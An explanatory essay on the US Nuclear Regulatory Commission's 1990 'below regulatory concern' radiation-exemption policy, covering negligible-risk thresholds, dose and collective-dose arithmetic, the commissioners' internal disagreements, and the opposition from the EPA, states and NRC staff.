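# The NRC's "below regulatory concern" policy and why negligible-risk thresholds are hard to keep

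## What a negligible-risk threshold is and why regulators want one

A negligible-risk threshold is a stated level of risk below which a regulator requires no further reduction. Agencies have used such thresholds for food additives, pesticides, polluted land and workplace chemicals. In July 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, tried to set one for radiation. It announced doses below which it would stop requiring further control and called material under those limits "below regulatory concern" (BRC), a phrase from a 1985 statute. States, campaigners and members of Congress objected. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991, Congress revoked it in October 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew it in August 1993. Some other thresholds have also failed, but a few have lasted for decades. Lawmakers and companies now face a similar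 choice over artificial intelligence.

A regulator that sets a threshold may be claiming that there is no risk below it, that the risk is too small to justify the cost of control, or that the law allows the agency to ignore the risk. People often confuse these claims in public debate.

The claim that a dose carries no risk is a scientific one. For poisons that do not cause cancer, toxicologists have traditionally held that each person's body can tolerate some dose. Adler (2007) explains in *Why De Minimis?* that regulators take the highest dose with no observed effect in animals and divide it, typically by 100, to get a dose they can be reasonably certain is harmless. The NRC, however, wrote in its 1990 policy statement in the Federal Register that it "does not assert an absence or threshold of risk" at low doses of radiation.

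The NRC proposed to exempt a use of radioactive material if the public would still have adequate protection and further controls would either not reduce doses significantly or cost more than the reduction was worth. At a 1985 workshop summarised in *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987), Sheldon Meyers of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that an agency that puts a risk below regulatory concern is saying it has a finite budget and more important things to do, whereas dismissing the same risk as too small for society to care about is a value judgement. The EPA's radiation staff preferred to speak of regulatory concern because they could then avoid saying what level of risk is acceptable.

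Whether an agency may ignore a small risk depends on the statute. Lawyers use *de minimis* for the doctrine that an agency may ignore trifles even when the text of a statute seems to cover them. Philosophers and risk analysts use the phrase more loosely, for any risk small enough to ignore. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not first found a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* credits the ruling with pushing agencies towards numerical estimates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a stricter statute, which allowed cancer-causing drugs in farm animals only if they left "no residue" in food. The FDA had defined those words to permit residues with a negligible risk, but the Department of Justice concluded that the definition had no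 legal support, and the FDA proposed to delete it in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*.

### Dose, LNT and ALARA

Radiation dose measures the biological damage that radiation does to living tissue. The American unit is the rem, and small doses are given in thousandths of a rem, or millirem (mrem). One mrem is 0.01 millisievert. As of 2021, US rules limited the dose a member of the public could receive from a licensee's operations to 100 mrem a year. The main limit for workers was 5,000 mrem a year.

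Regulators convert dose to risk with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that any dose adds a risk of cancer in proportion to its size. In 1990 the NRC estimated the chance of a fatal cancer at 5 in 10,000 per rem. At that rate, 1 mrem carries a chance of 5 in 10 million, and 1 mrem every year for 70 years carries a lifetime risk of 3.5 in 100,000.

The model also lets regulators add the doses of everyone exposed into a collective dose, measured in person-rem. A thousand people who receive 1 rem each have a collective dose of 1,000 person-rem, and so do a million people who receive 1 mrem each. LNT predicts an average of half a death in each group.

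Scientists have disputed LNT for decades. Some data fit it, while other data suggest that small doses carry less risk than it predicts, or perhaps no detectable risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) rejected three petitions to abandon the model because nobody had produced convincing evidence of a safe dose. The agency added that it uses LNT only as a cautious basis for its rules, not to assess the actual risk of low doses. Death tolls calculated by multiplying tiny doses by large populations therefore deserve some suspicion, and the NRC labelled its own 1990 lifetime figures "hypothetical".

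Besides meeting dose limits, licensees must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This means making every reasonable effort to stay as far below the limits as is practical, given the available technology and the costs and benefits of improvement. If LNT is right, every further reduction does some good, however low the dose already is, and ALARA requires licensees to make that reduction if it is reasonable. Licensees don't have to spend without limit, but ALARA specifies no level at which they may stop looking for improvements. The NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register that it had never defined how much remaining risk was low enough.

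In 1983, John Gibbons, who directed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observed that policymakers can treat everyone fairly if they can point to a harmless dose, but otherwise must discuss how much risk is acceptable, which is far harder. The National Academies later reprinted the passage. A negligible-risk threshold is a policy decision that takes the place of a harmless dose.

### The case for a threshold

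Cyril Comar, an emeritus professor at Cornell who directed environmental assessment at the Electric Power Research Institute, made an early and influential case in *Science* in January 1979. His editorial, which Whipple reprints, starts from the risks that people already run. An American child aged one to four had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying in 1975. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 would have raised that to 1.014 in 1,425. Comar proposed four guidelines:

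- eliminate any risk that carries no benefit or is easily avoided;
- eliminate any risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more, unless it carries clearly overriding benefits;
- ignore "for the time being" any risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or less, unless it is useless or easily avoided;
- study the risks in between, and weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting.

Comar argued that attempts to protect an unfortunate few tend to raise risks for everybody else, though he offered no figures. He also thought the argument very hard to defend politically when only the few can be identified.

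The NRC relied on a more modest version of the argument from scarce resources. It pointed out that everything is slightly radioactive, and that smoke detectors containing a little radioactive material were already in wide use without continuing controls. Inspectors who spent time on such things would have less time for serious hazards.

Regulators also wanted consistency. An agency that grants exemptions one at a time may tolerate a risk in a consumer product that it forbids on a cleaned-up site. In *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, Ricci, Cox and Baram (1987) attributed part of the problem to Congress, whose statutes sometimes set absolute requirements that nobody can meet or leave responsibilities unclear, so courts have to settle the matter at considerable cost.

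A threshold also lets licensees know when they have done enough. The owner of a closed nuclear plant cannot set aside enough money for cleanup without knowing how clean the site must be. Under the 1990 policy, a licensee that met the conditions of an exemption would have had no further duty under ALARA to reduce doses from the exempted material.

Supporters could add that agencies already ignored many small risks, so a threshold would merely make the practice explicit. Critics saw harm in making it explicit. At the 1985 workshop, Richard Ayres argued that a formal threshold would give undeserved moral legitimacy to creating small risks, which might limit compensation in the courts and make later regulation harder. National Academies material from the same period includes a similar worry about risks that regulators had tolerated only for practical reasons.

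### Where one in a million came from

The most common threshold for cancer-causing chemicals is an added lifetime risk of one in a million. It entered federal rules through the FDA's attempt to define "no residue" for the 1962 animal-drug exception to the Delaney clause, which bars food additives found to cause cancer. The exception worked tolerably while laboratories could detect only fairly large residues. As instruments improved, chemists found traces where they had once reported none. The FDA then had to specify how sensitive a test must be, and so how much undetected residue it would accept.

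*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* contains extracts from FDA notices that show how the agency's threshold changed. (DES was a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle.) In 1973 the FDA proposed a risk of one in 100 million, a figure it took from a 1961 method by Mantel and Bryan for estimating low-dose cancer risks from animal tests. It called the resulting exposure level "arbitrary but conservative". Many commenters found it too strict. In its final rule of February 1977, the FDA raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million, and noted for comparison that the average risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year.

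When the FDA proposed the rule again in 1979, it said the permitted risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress meant to allow. The agency found it difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and chose one in a million because it was more cautious. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks 2019), a memoir by a former FDA scientist, credits the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, with the move to one in a million. In the 1987 *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, the agency cited a "clear consensus" that risks of that order were insignificant, although there was less agreement about higher risks.

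The figure then spread beyond animal drugs. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, found that it was commonly used in cleaning up hazardous waste sites, with large economic effects. But agencies never used a uniform threshold. Adler notes that OSHA declined to regulate a workplace carcinogen only when the risk over a working life was substantially below one in 1,000. On the NRC's assumptions, a lifetime risk of one in a million corresponds to about 0.03 mrem a year, far below the 1 and 10 mrem that the NRC chose in 1990.

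### Small risks add up

The main objection to thresholds is that small risks add up. The United States has about 340 million people. If each of them bore an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, about 340 would develop cancer as a result over 70 years, or roughly five a year. A hundred sources at the same level would cause 34,000 cancers, nearly 500 a year, and raise each person's added risk to one in 10,000. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that keeping each chemical below the threshold is little comfort if there are hundreds of chemicals. Comar's cut-off, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, is much looser than the FDA's. If the whole population bore that risk from a single source, 3,400 people would die annually.

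These totals are upper limits, because agencies usually apply the one-in-a-million risk level to someone with unusually high exposure, such as the person most exposed to an air pollutant or a consumer who eats more of an additive than 90% of people do. Almost everyone else is exposed to less, and few sources reach the whole country, so the real toll would be smaller.

Agencies have also tended to consider the size of the population at risk. Two studies in Whipple, one by Travis and Richter and the other by Milvy, compared risks that federal agencies had regulated with risks they had left alone. Agencies usually acted when the entire US population faced a lifetime risk above one in a million. For small groups, the dividing line was typically nearer one in 10,000. This practice answers part of the objection because it accounts for how many people each source affects, but it doesn't address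 the number of sources. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected thresholds to be harmless or useful in most cases, but warned that the risk people actually bear can differ greatly from the nominal level. He recommended judging a threshold by all the risks it allows, taken together.

### Is it rational to ignore a small risk?

Several philosophers doubt that a threshold has any place in good decision-making. Adler begins with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, in which the value of a policy is a weighted average. If *p* is the probability of some harm under the policy, then

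value = *p* × (expected welfare if the harm occurs) + (1 − *p*) × (expected welfare if it does not).

The weight of the harm falls smoothly as *p* shrinks, and the formula never justifies treating *p* as zero. Adler thinks moral theories of individual rights do not justify a threshold either. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with another person, for thrills, using a bomb that has a one in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the victim has surely been wronged, however small the risk was.

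*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) gives a more everyday case. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores risks below a threshold, it must rank the paints as equally good, although the one without the chemical is plainly better. The paper also distinguishes ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a serious side effect for the sake of a cure, but only after weighing it, whereas an ignored risk is never weighed.

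Comar's guidelines would handle the paint correctly because they require eliminating any easily avoided risk, however small. The NRC's policy had no equivalent rule. The agency said it would not consider whether an exempted use brought a net benefit to society, because it regarded that as a question for the people affected.

The best defence of thresholds is that officials have limited time and information. The NRC argued that no further analysis of costs and risks was necessary below its dose criteria. A rule that saves analysis can do more good than harm even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Adler accepts that some thresholds may be justified this way, but he objects that nobody has supplied a method for telling which ones save enough effort to be worth their mistakes.

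### How the risks are divided

A threshold also needs a unit, such as one chemical, one waste site, one year or one town. In a 2002 article that Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss at length, Martin Peterson considered several ways to set a threshold, including comparing a risk with natural risks. In the National Academies' *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg described a Swedish suggestion to set the threshold for carcinogens such as arsenic at 10% of the natural background. Peterson objected that some natural risks, such as radon gas, are not negligible, and that some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

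Another approach is to ignore harms that nobody could detect afterwards. Peterson borrowed an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which three substances each add half a percentage point to the chance of death. If almost nobody otherwise dies of the disease a substance causes, its victims are easy to identify. If 10% of people die of the disease anyway, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. The added risk is the same in both cases, so detectability seems a poor guide to which risks matter.

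Peterson also found any exact number arbitrary, since there is no reason to ignore a risk of one in a million but not a slightly larger one. He settled for a vague limit, with no sharp border between risks that are clearly negligible and risks that clearly are not. He thought a risk of one in a million million was safely negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even that risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, it would mean 100 million deaths.

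If the number of people matters, someone has to decide which people to count. Suppose that 34,000 towns of 10,000 people each consider a chemical with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Each town faces a 1% chance of a single case and may reasonably decide to ignore it. Together they can expect 340 cases. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that local decisions can treat a virtually certain death as negligible. They argue that a decision for the whole population over time would avoid this, but the regulator would have to foresee every other chemical that might later be exempted, and the threshold would no longer save any effort. This second point seems overstated. A regulator can estimate the national effect of one exemption without predicting all the others, and it can revise earlier exemptions as the total grows, as long as it keeps track of that total.

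Martin Smith tried to remove the threshold's dependence on the units into which risks are divided. His *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) bases the threshold on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need, rather than how probable it is. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) describes his example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. With a probability threshold of 1 in 15,000, a buyer may ignore the risk of each type but not the risk of asbestos of either type. Abnormality does not add up as probability does, so dividing the risk by type makes no difference under Smith's approach.

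The drawback of ignoring abnormal dangers is that they can be probable, severe or cheap to prevent. An extreme concentration of radon is both more abnormal and more harmful than an ordinary one, so a regulator following Smith's rule could end up ignoring the worst case. Smith has since answered these objections and suggested modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The idea may be of little use for low-dose radiation anyway. If a radiation-induced cancer is a matter of chance, like a losing lottery ticket, it needs no special explanation and so would not count as abnormal.

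The NRC's dose criteria applied to each "practice", such as the disposal of a given type of waste or the sale of a given consumer product. The Federal Register statement called the definition of a practice "a critical feature" of any exemption. The NRC promised to define practices broadly, to forbid companies from diluting or splitting up material to meet the criteria, and to consider the combined effect of several exemptions on the same person. It set the dose criteria in advance but would define each practice later, as it decided on each exemption.

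## The 1990 policy: which exposures it exempted and how the numbers were chosen

In the 1985 statute, "below regulatory concern" referred only to waste. Five years earlier Congress had made each state responsible for disposing of the low-level radioactive waste produced within its borders and encouraged states to form regional compacts to share the work. The 1985 act added deadlines and penalties. Section 10, which is still in the U.S. Code under the title *Radioactive waste below regulatory concern*, gave the NRC until July 1986 to set up a procedure for petitions to exempt "specific radioactive waste streams" that contained very little radioactivity. The NRC had to exempt a waste stream if it found that regulation was not necessary to protect public health and safety.

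Most of this waste was clothing, rags, paper, wood and plastic from the radiation areas of nuclear plants. In a March 1990 letter to a West Virginia campaigner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) reported the industry's estimate that such material made up 30% of its low-level waste by volume but held only about 0.01% of the radioactivity. Sending it to ordinary landfills would free considerable space at licensed sites.

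Congress did not specify how small a risk had to be for the NRC to exempt waste from regulation. *Below Regulatory Concern* (Geer 2011), a law student's note, cites a House committee's instruction that waste "that may be a possible threat" must not escape careful regulation. It concludes that the NRC could exempt only waste that posed no possible threat. Under that reading, section 10 would allow almost no exemptions, since under LNT all radioactive waste poses some threat.

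The NRC issued its first policy statement on 29 August 1986. According to *NRC Releases BRC Policy as Final Rule* (1986), in the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, the commissioners released it without a public hearing, a week or two before even their own staff expected it. The statement contained 14 criteria for petitions seeking quick handling (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1989). Under these criteria, the waste could not expose any member of the public to more than "a few millirem" a year, its potential for recycling had to be negligible, and the landfill that received it must not need radiation monitoring. Rules that granted petitions would bind Agreement States, which regulate certain nuclear materials under agreements with the NRC, because, the agency said, waste producers in every state were competing for the same disposal space.

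In *Radioactive Waste Below Regulatory Concern; Generic Rulemaking* (1986), published a few months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered writing one general rule for such waste instead of waiting for petitions. Neither route had produced an exemption by March 1990.

### One number for every use

In March 1988 the commissioners asked the staff for options for a policy with a single, generic exposure number (Beckjord, 1988, *Office Concurrence Request*). In December they published a proposal that covered any use of radioactive material, not just waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989) enclosed the proposal in a letter to Senator Alan Dixon the following year.

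The proposed number was 10 mrem a year. The commissioners believed that most people care little about an annual risk of death below about 1 in 100,000, the same level that Comar had suggested in 1979. The NRC then put the risk of fatal cancer at 2 in 10,000 per rem. Ten mrem is 0.01 rem, so the annual risk was

0.01 × 2 in 10,000 = 2 in a million,

or one-fifth of the level that the commissioners thought people ignored. By 1990 the NRC had raised its estimate to 5 in 10,000 per rem. The same 10 mrem now carried an annual risk of 5 in a million, half of the 1-in-100,000 level. The commissioners kept the 10 mrem anyway. In the final statement they dropped the argument from 1 in 100,000 and defended the number by comparing it with natural radiation.

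The higher estimate had good support. In December 1989 the National Research Council published BEIR V, a major review of low-level radiation. It put the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a single dose of 10 rem at about 0.8%, or 8 in 10,000 per rem. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff halved this figure because doses spread over weeks or months appear to do less harm. The result was 4 in 10,000 per rem, slightly below their own estimate.

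The other numbers came from the commissioners. The 1988 proposal, which drew comments from more than 200 people and organisations, had only asked whether the policy needed a limit on collective dose. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989) records that in October 1989 all the commissioners agreed to reject the staff's draft policy. They asked for a new one with the 10 mrem criterion, an interim limit of 1 mrem for products used by the general public, a collective limit of 1,000 person-rem a year, and permission to leave individual doses of 0.1 mrem or less out of the collective total. They also wanted language that an average lay person could understand.

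Some of the NRC's advisers thought two of these numbers too strict. In the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste's *Commission Policy Statement on Exemptions from Regulatory Control* (1990), its chairman, Dade Moeller, wrote that nobody could directly measure doses of 1 mrem or 0.1 mrem a year. The committee suggested 3 to 5 mrem for each source and a cut-off of 1 mrem for the collective total. It also praised the draft's title, "Exemptions from Regulatory Control", and called the older name a misnomer, but the commissioners went back to the older name.

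Kenneth Carr, the NRC's chairman, announced the policy on 27 June 1990. Newspaper articles the next day, including the Roanoke Times' *NRC Plans to Exempt Low-Level Nuclear Waste* (1990), reported that the policy could lead to radioactive waste being recycled or put in landfills. It took effect on 3 July, when it appeared in the Federal Register.

### What the policy covered

The NRC listed four kinds of practice that it might exempt:

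- releasing land and buildings that still held some radioactivity, such as a closed nuclear plant, for unrestricted public use;
- distributing consumer products that contained small amounts of radioactive material;
- disposing of very low-level waste somewhere other than a licensed site;
- recycling slightly contaminated equipment and materials.

Only the disposal of waste fell under section 10. For the other exemptions, the NRC cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed it to exempt materials that posed no unreasonable risk. Allowing exemptions for recycling was a marked change from 1986. As late as November 1989, the NRC had assured Senator Dixon that waste could be exempted only if it had negligible potential for recycling. That condition applied to petitions about waste, but the new policy let a company seek an exemption for recycling itself.

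To exempt each practice under the policy, the NRC would still have to write a rule or change a licence, and it promised to invite public comment unless a general exemption already applied. An applicant had to describe the material, estimate the doses and consider accidents and misuse. Because nobody can measure such small doses in the people who receive them, the applicant would measure the radioactivity before release and use a model to estimate how people might come into contact with it. The NRC expected cautious assumptions to make the calculated doses higher than the real ones.

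The NRC required no further analysis of costs and risks for practices whose doses fell below its dose criteria. It could also exempt a practice that exceeded the criteria if individual doses were small or unlikely, further reductions were neither easy nor significant, and the collective dose was as low as reasonably achievable. It said it would consider exempting practices whose continuing doses exceeded a small fraction of 100 mrem a year only in unusual circumstances.

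### The limits on individual dose

The 10 mrem criterion applied to the average dose in the "critical group", the people whom a practice would expose most, so some members of that group could receive more than 10 mrem. The Federal Register statement included risk estimates at several doses for a person who received the same dose every year for 70 years. The last column below compares those lifetime risks with the one-in-a-million benchmark.

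| Dose per year | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Risk from 70 years of doses | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mrem | 5 in 100,000 | 3.5 in 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 10 mrem | 5 in a million | 3.5 in 10,000 | 350 |
| 1 mrem | 5 in 10 million | 3.5 in 100,000 | 35 |
| 0.1 mrem | 5 in 100 million | 3.5 in a million | 3.5 |

A practice could therefore meet the NRC's main criterion while imposing a lifetime risk about 350 times the level the FDA considered negligible for residues in meat. The comparison is rough, and in one respect it favours the NRC, because the NRC counted only fatal cancers. The commissioners knew about the gap and noted that the FDA and the EPA treated a lifetime risk of one in a million as insignificant.

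They preferred to describe 10 mrem a year as a relative increase of about 0.25% in a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, which would raise a risk of about 14% to about 14.035%.

For practices that spread radioactive material widely, such as consumer products and recycled metal, the NRC set a stricter criterion of 1 mrem, because one person might own several exempt products and live near an exempt site. If ten practices each gave that person 10 mrem, the total would reach 100 mrem, the limit for members of the public. Commissioner James Curtiss, who published separate views alongside the policy, wanted to make the 1 mrem criterion permanent. Carr replied that it should stay interim because the NRC didn't yet know how many exemptions companies would request, and 1 mrem might prove too strict if they requested few.

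The NRC's promise to monitor the combined doses would have been difficult to keep with the information it had. In a plan to carry out the policy, filed with Chilk's memo, the staff wrote that since 1983 companies had reported only every five years on the exempt products they distributed. This made it hard to follow trends, and the staff wanted annual reports again. They also ruled out measuring any health effects of the policy directly, because no study could detect them, so the NRC would have to rely on periodic reviews of estimated doses.

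### Comparisons with natural radiation

The NRC did not claim that low doses were free of risk, so it justified 10 mrem by arguing that a practice protects people adequately if its risks are comparable to those they already accept without much effort to reduce them. Excluding radon, natural radiation gives a resident of Washington, DC, about 90 mrem a year and a resident of Denver about 160 mrem. People don't seem to consider the difference when they decide where to live. Nor do they worry about the extra dose from a brick house, or the 5 mrem from a return flight across the country. The NRC concluded that the public commonly accepts differences of 5 to 10 mrem.

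These comparisons put the dose in proportion. The average American received about 360 mrem a year from all sources, about 300 mrem of it natural, so 10 mrem would have added less than 3%. But the comparisons are weak evidence that people consent to such a dose. Someone who has never heard that brick is more radioactive than wood has not accepted the difference. People who move to Denver also get something in return for the extra radiation, which may not be true of people who live near a landfill.

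The comparison with Denver doesn't determine a number either, since it could have justified 60 mrem a year as easily as 10. On the NRC's assumptions, an extra 70 mrem a year for 70 years carries a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 400, which few people would call negligible if a company imposed it.

The agency was less careful in its letters than in the policy. It told Senator Dixon that nobody had proved low doses to be harmful, and it quoted BEIR V's statement to the West Virginia campaigner that the possibility of no risk at background levels "cannot be ruled out". Both statements were accurate, but they suggested that the policy depended on doubts about LNT, even though the NRC had used LNT for all its risk calculations.

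### How large a collective dose to allow

The collective criterion limited the total harm from each practice. A practice at the limit of 1,000 person-rem a year would cause an estimated 0.5 deaths a year, which the Federal Register statement described as less than one health effect.

Curtiss supported the policy as a whole but wanted a limit of 100 person-rem, the level recommended by the International Atomic Energy Agency. He pointed out that all the operating reactors in the country together had exposed the public to only about a tenth of 1,000 person-rem in 1986 through their routine releases. He also worried about the number of exemptions. If the NRC approved 15 practices at or near 1,000 person-rem each, he expected between 5 and 10 "excess health effects" a year. The policy's risk estimate gives 7.5 deaths:

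15 × 1,000 person-rem × 5 in 10,000 = 7.5.

With Curtiss's limit the answer would be 0.75.

Carr answered that the NRC had doubted whether it needed a collective limit. Most commenters, including the Health Physics Society, had opposed one. He also cited a United Nations scientific committee, which had concluded in 1988 that collective doses give reasonable estimates of harm only at about 10,000 person-rem or more, and that at a few hundred person-rem the most likely number of deaths is zero. But a practice can still cause deaths when the most likely number in any year is zero. If it causes an average of 0.5 deaths a year, there will be none in about 60% of years, but about five in a decade.

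Carr also argued that the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had already exempted products with collective doses in this range. The table combines his figures with dates from a list attached to the staff plan. The numbers of deaths are calculated from the policy's risk estimate.

| Product | Exempt since | Collective dose per year | Estimated deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
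| Gas mantles for lanterns, containing thorium | 1947 | 8,600 person-rem | 4.3 |
| Watches with tritium paint on their dials | 1961 | 1,200 person-rem | 0.6 |
| Smoke detectors | 1969 | 800 person-rem | 0.4 |

Carr described these as decisions "that the public found acceptable". He cited no evidence that people who bought watches or lanterns knew about the radiation. Two of the three products exceeded the new limit, the mantles by a wide margin. The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste had warned in January that the NRC might have to reconsider the exemptions for watches and smoke detectors because both appeared to exceed 1,000 person-rem. The committee preferred a variable limit that would allow larger collective doses when each person received a smaller dose.

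A limit of 100 person-rem would not necessarily have removed smoke detectors from homes. Curtiss noted that the NRC could still exempt a practice with a higher collective dose if the applicant's analysis showed that the dose was as low as reasonably achievable. The staff planned to tighten the rules for smoke detectors under the new policy. The existing rule allowed an individual dose of 5 mrem a year, but manufacturers had improved their designs and generally met 1 mrem already.

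Carr put the reactors' 1986 collective dose at 110 person-rem and acknowledged that it was low because plants did better than the NRC's design objectives required. This seems to support Curtiss's case more than Carr's, because an exemption would have removed the duty to keep making such improvements.

Carr said the NRC had not decided whether the limit would apply to the clean-up of all closed nuclear sites as one practice or to each site separately. If 100 sites each qualified separately at 1,000 person-rem, the estimated toll would be 50 deaths a year, compared with at most 0.5 under a single limit.

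Another gap was that applicants could leave anyone who received less than 0.1 mrem a year out of the collective dose. The NRC thought that including such small doses would complicate the calculations and suggest more certainty than the estimates had. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American expert body, had recommended a higher cut-off of 1 mrem. But if a product gave 0.09 mrem a year to each of 250 million people, roughly the American population in 1990, the collective dose would be 22,500 person-rem a year. Applicants could have counted that dose as zero, although LNT predicts that it would cause about 11 deaths a year.

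### ALARA and the question of social worth

Curtiss and Carr disagreed less about ALARA than their exchange suggests. Curtiss wanted the policy to call its criteria "floors" to ALARA, below which licensees would not have to analyse further reductions. He found it confusing that the NRC released licensees from this duty and then encouraged them to reduce doses voluntarily. He suspected that the commissioners were partly hedging against stricter standards from the EPA. Carr agreed that the criteria were floors, but said it would be wrong to tell licensees that they could not reduce doses further, which Curtiss had not proposed.

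The 1988 proposal and the 1990 policy differed more deeply on whether the NRC should judge if a practice was worth doing. Radiation protection traditionally rests on three principles: dose limits, keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and justification, the requirement that a use of radiation do more good than harm. In 1988 the NRC listed uses that it considered socially unacceptable however trivial the dose, including radioactive material in toys, food and cosmetics. It also asked whether it should reject products that had economical non-radioactive alternatives. In 1990 it left such questions to "affected elements of society", although it might still refuse to exempt products for children because of their risks.

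Curtiss thought this would lead to odd results. The NRC might refuse to exempt a radioactive pacifier while approving a product for the general public that incidentally exposed more children. He wanted the NRC to keep the power to reject a practice regardless of its risk, and pointed out that it already made such judgements, openly or not. The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste also wanted to discourage "frivolous" uses.

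Carr replied that such decisions lay outside the NRC's expertise and would look like the commissioners' personal preferences. He said the EPA did not ask whether producing hazardous waste was worthwhile before regulating it. He thought customers, suppliers and residents near contaminated sites should decide instead. This is plausible for a labelled smoke detector, which a customer can decline to buy. It is harder to see how people could refuse recycled metal they didn't know was radioactive, or how residents near a landfill could decide once the NRC had exempted the waste.

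NRC regulations banned outright the addition of radioactive material to food, drinks, cosmetics, drugs and toys. The new policy judged products by dose alone, which left no obvious basis for singling out products such as toys. In its plan, the staff suggested that the agency might have to modify the bans to make them consistent with the policy, and warned that this could provoke controversy and public opposition.

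### Whether states could be stricter

In October 1989 the commissioners asked their general counsel whether they could require Agreement States to adopt criteria identical to the NRC's. In the final policy they stressed the need for uniform standards. Some states wanted to decide for themselves which wastes to exempt, because they feared federal exemptions would undermine their efforts to develop new disposal sites.

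Curtiss accepted uniform standards for most practices but not for the disposal of low-level waste. Congress had given the states responsibility for that waste and, in his view, considerable freedom over how to handle it. He thought a state should be free to send exempt waste to a licensed site. The shortage of disposal space that the NRC had cited in 1986 no longer seemed to apply, since several new sites were under development. He had heard only anecdotes about a safety benefit, such as truck drivers receiving less radiation if they took waste to a local landfill rather than across the country. Without a better safety argument, he found it "incongruous" for the NRC to call a risk too small for its concern and still dictate how a state must treat it.

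Carr relied on the text of the 1985 act, which gave states no new authority to regulate radiation hazards or to treat waste in ways incompatible with NRC rules. Congress had expressly allowed states to set stricter standards for uranium mill waste, but the 1985 act included no such permission. He also thought that rules for waste could not be separated from rules for cleaning up old sites. One state might release a site for public use while its neighbour required soil with the same level of radioactivity to go to a licensed facility. Plant owners would then not know how much money to set aside.

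Carr had the clearer statutory argument, and his example described a real difficulty for companies. The example did not answer Curtiss's safety point, though, because a state that sent more waste to licensed sites would not expose its residents to greater risk from landfills. The commissioners postponed the formal decision until they wrote rules for particular practices. But they had already said in 1986 that rules exempting waste would bind Agreement States, so the states had little reason to expect a different answer.

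## How the policy was defeated, 1990 to 1993

The commissioners knew before they published the policy that the EPA, several states and some of their own staff disliked it. The EPA, which has general federal responsibility for radiation standards, had commented in February 1989 on the proposal the NRC issued two months earlier. The *Chronology of the Development of the NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" Policy* (1990), which Representative George Miller's office prepared for a House hearing, quotes the EPA's comments: "We do not believe the policy would adequately protect public health." The EPA considered 10 mrem a year too high and thought it "totally inappropriate" to contemplate exposures as high as 100 mrem. It also saw no scientific basis for leaving tiny doses out of a collective total, since under LNT they carry the same risk per unit as larger ones.

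In April 1989 the EPA sent the White House budget office its own draft rule, which would have limited anyone's dose from all exempt waste combined to 4 mrem a year. The NRC's 10 mrem limit applied to each practice separately. Miller's staff calculated that a person could receive 50 mrem a year if reactors, hospitals, research laboratories, industry and the Department of Energy each used the full 10 mrem. That is a worst case, because the same person would have to be among those most exposed to all five.

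The EPA's limit was itself a negligible-risk threshold, and a fairly loose one. On the NRC's 1990 assumptions, a person who received 4 mrem every year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of

70 × 0.004 rem × 5 in 10,000 = 1.4 in 10,000,

or 140 times one in a million. The two agencies agreed that some radioactive waste needed no special disposal. They disagreed about how much, and about whether to count doses by practice or in total. The EPA's draft was still at the budget office in July 1990, partly because the NRC and the Department of Energy thought its dose limits were too low.

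Some NRC staff had also wanted a stricter number. In June 1988 the agency's experts met in Baltimore and agreed on 1 mrem per practice. The next month Victor Stello, the NRC's top staff official, told them to raise it to 10 mrem because he considered 1 mrem impractical. Robert Bernero, the acting head of the office that regulated nuclear materials, objected in writing. He warned that people might receive doses from many exempt practices at once, and that the agency would find it hard to correct mistakes after exempt material had left its control. His office withdrew the objection after Stello's staff added a collective limit of 100 person-rem, but the commissioners removed that limit two weeks later.

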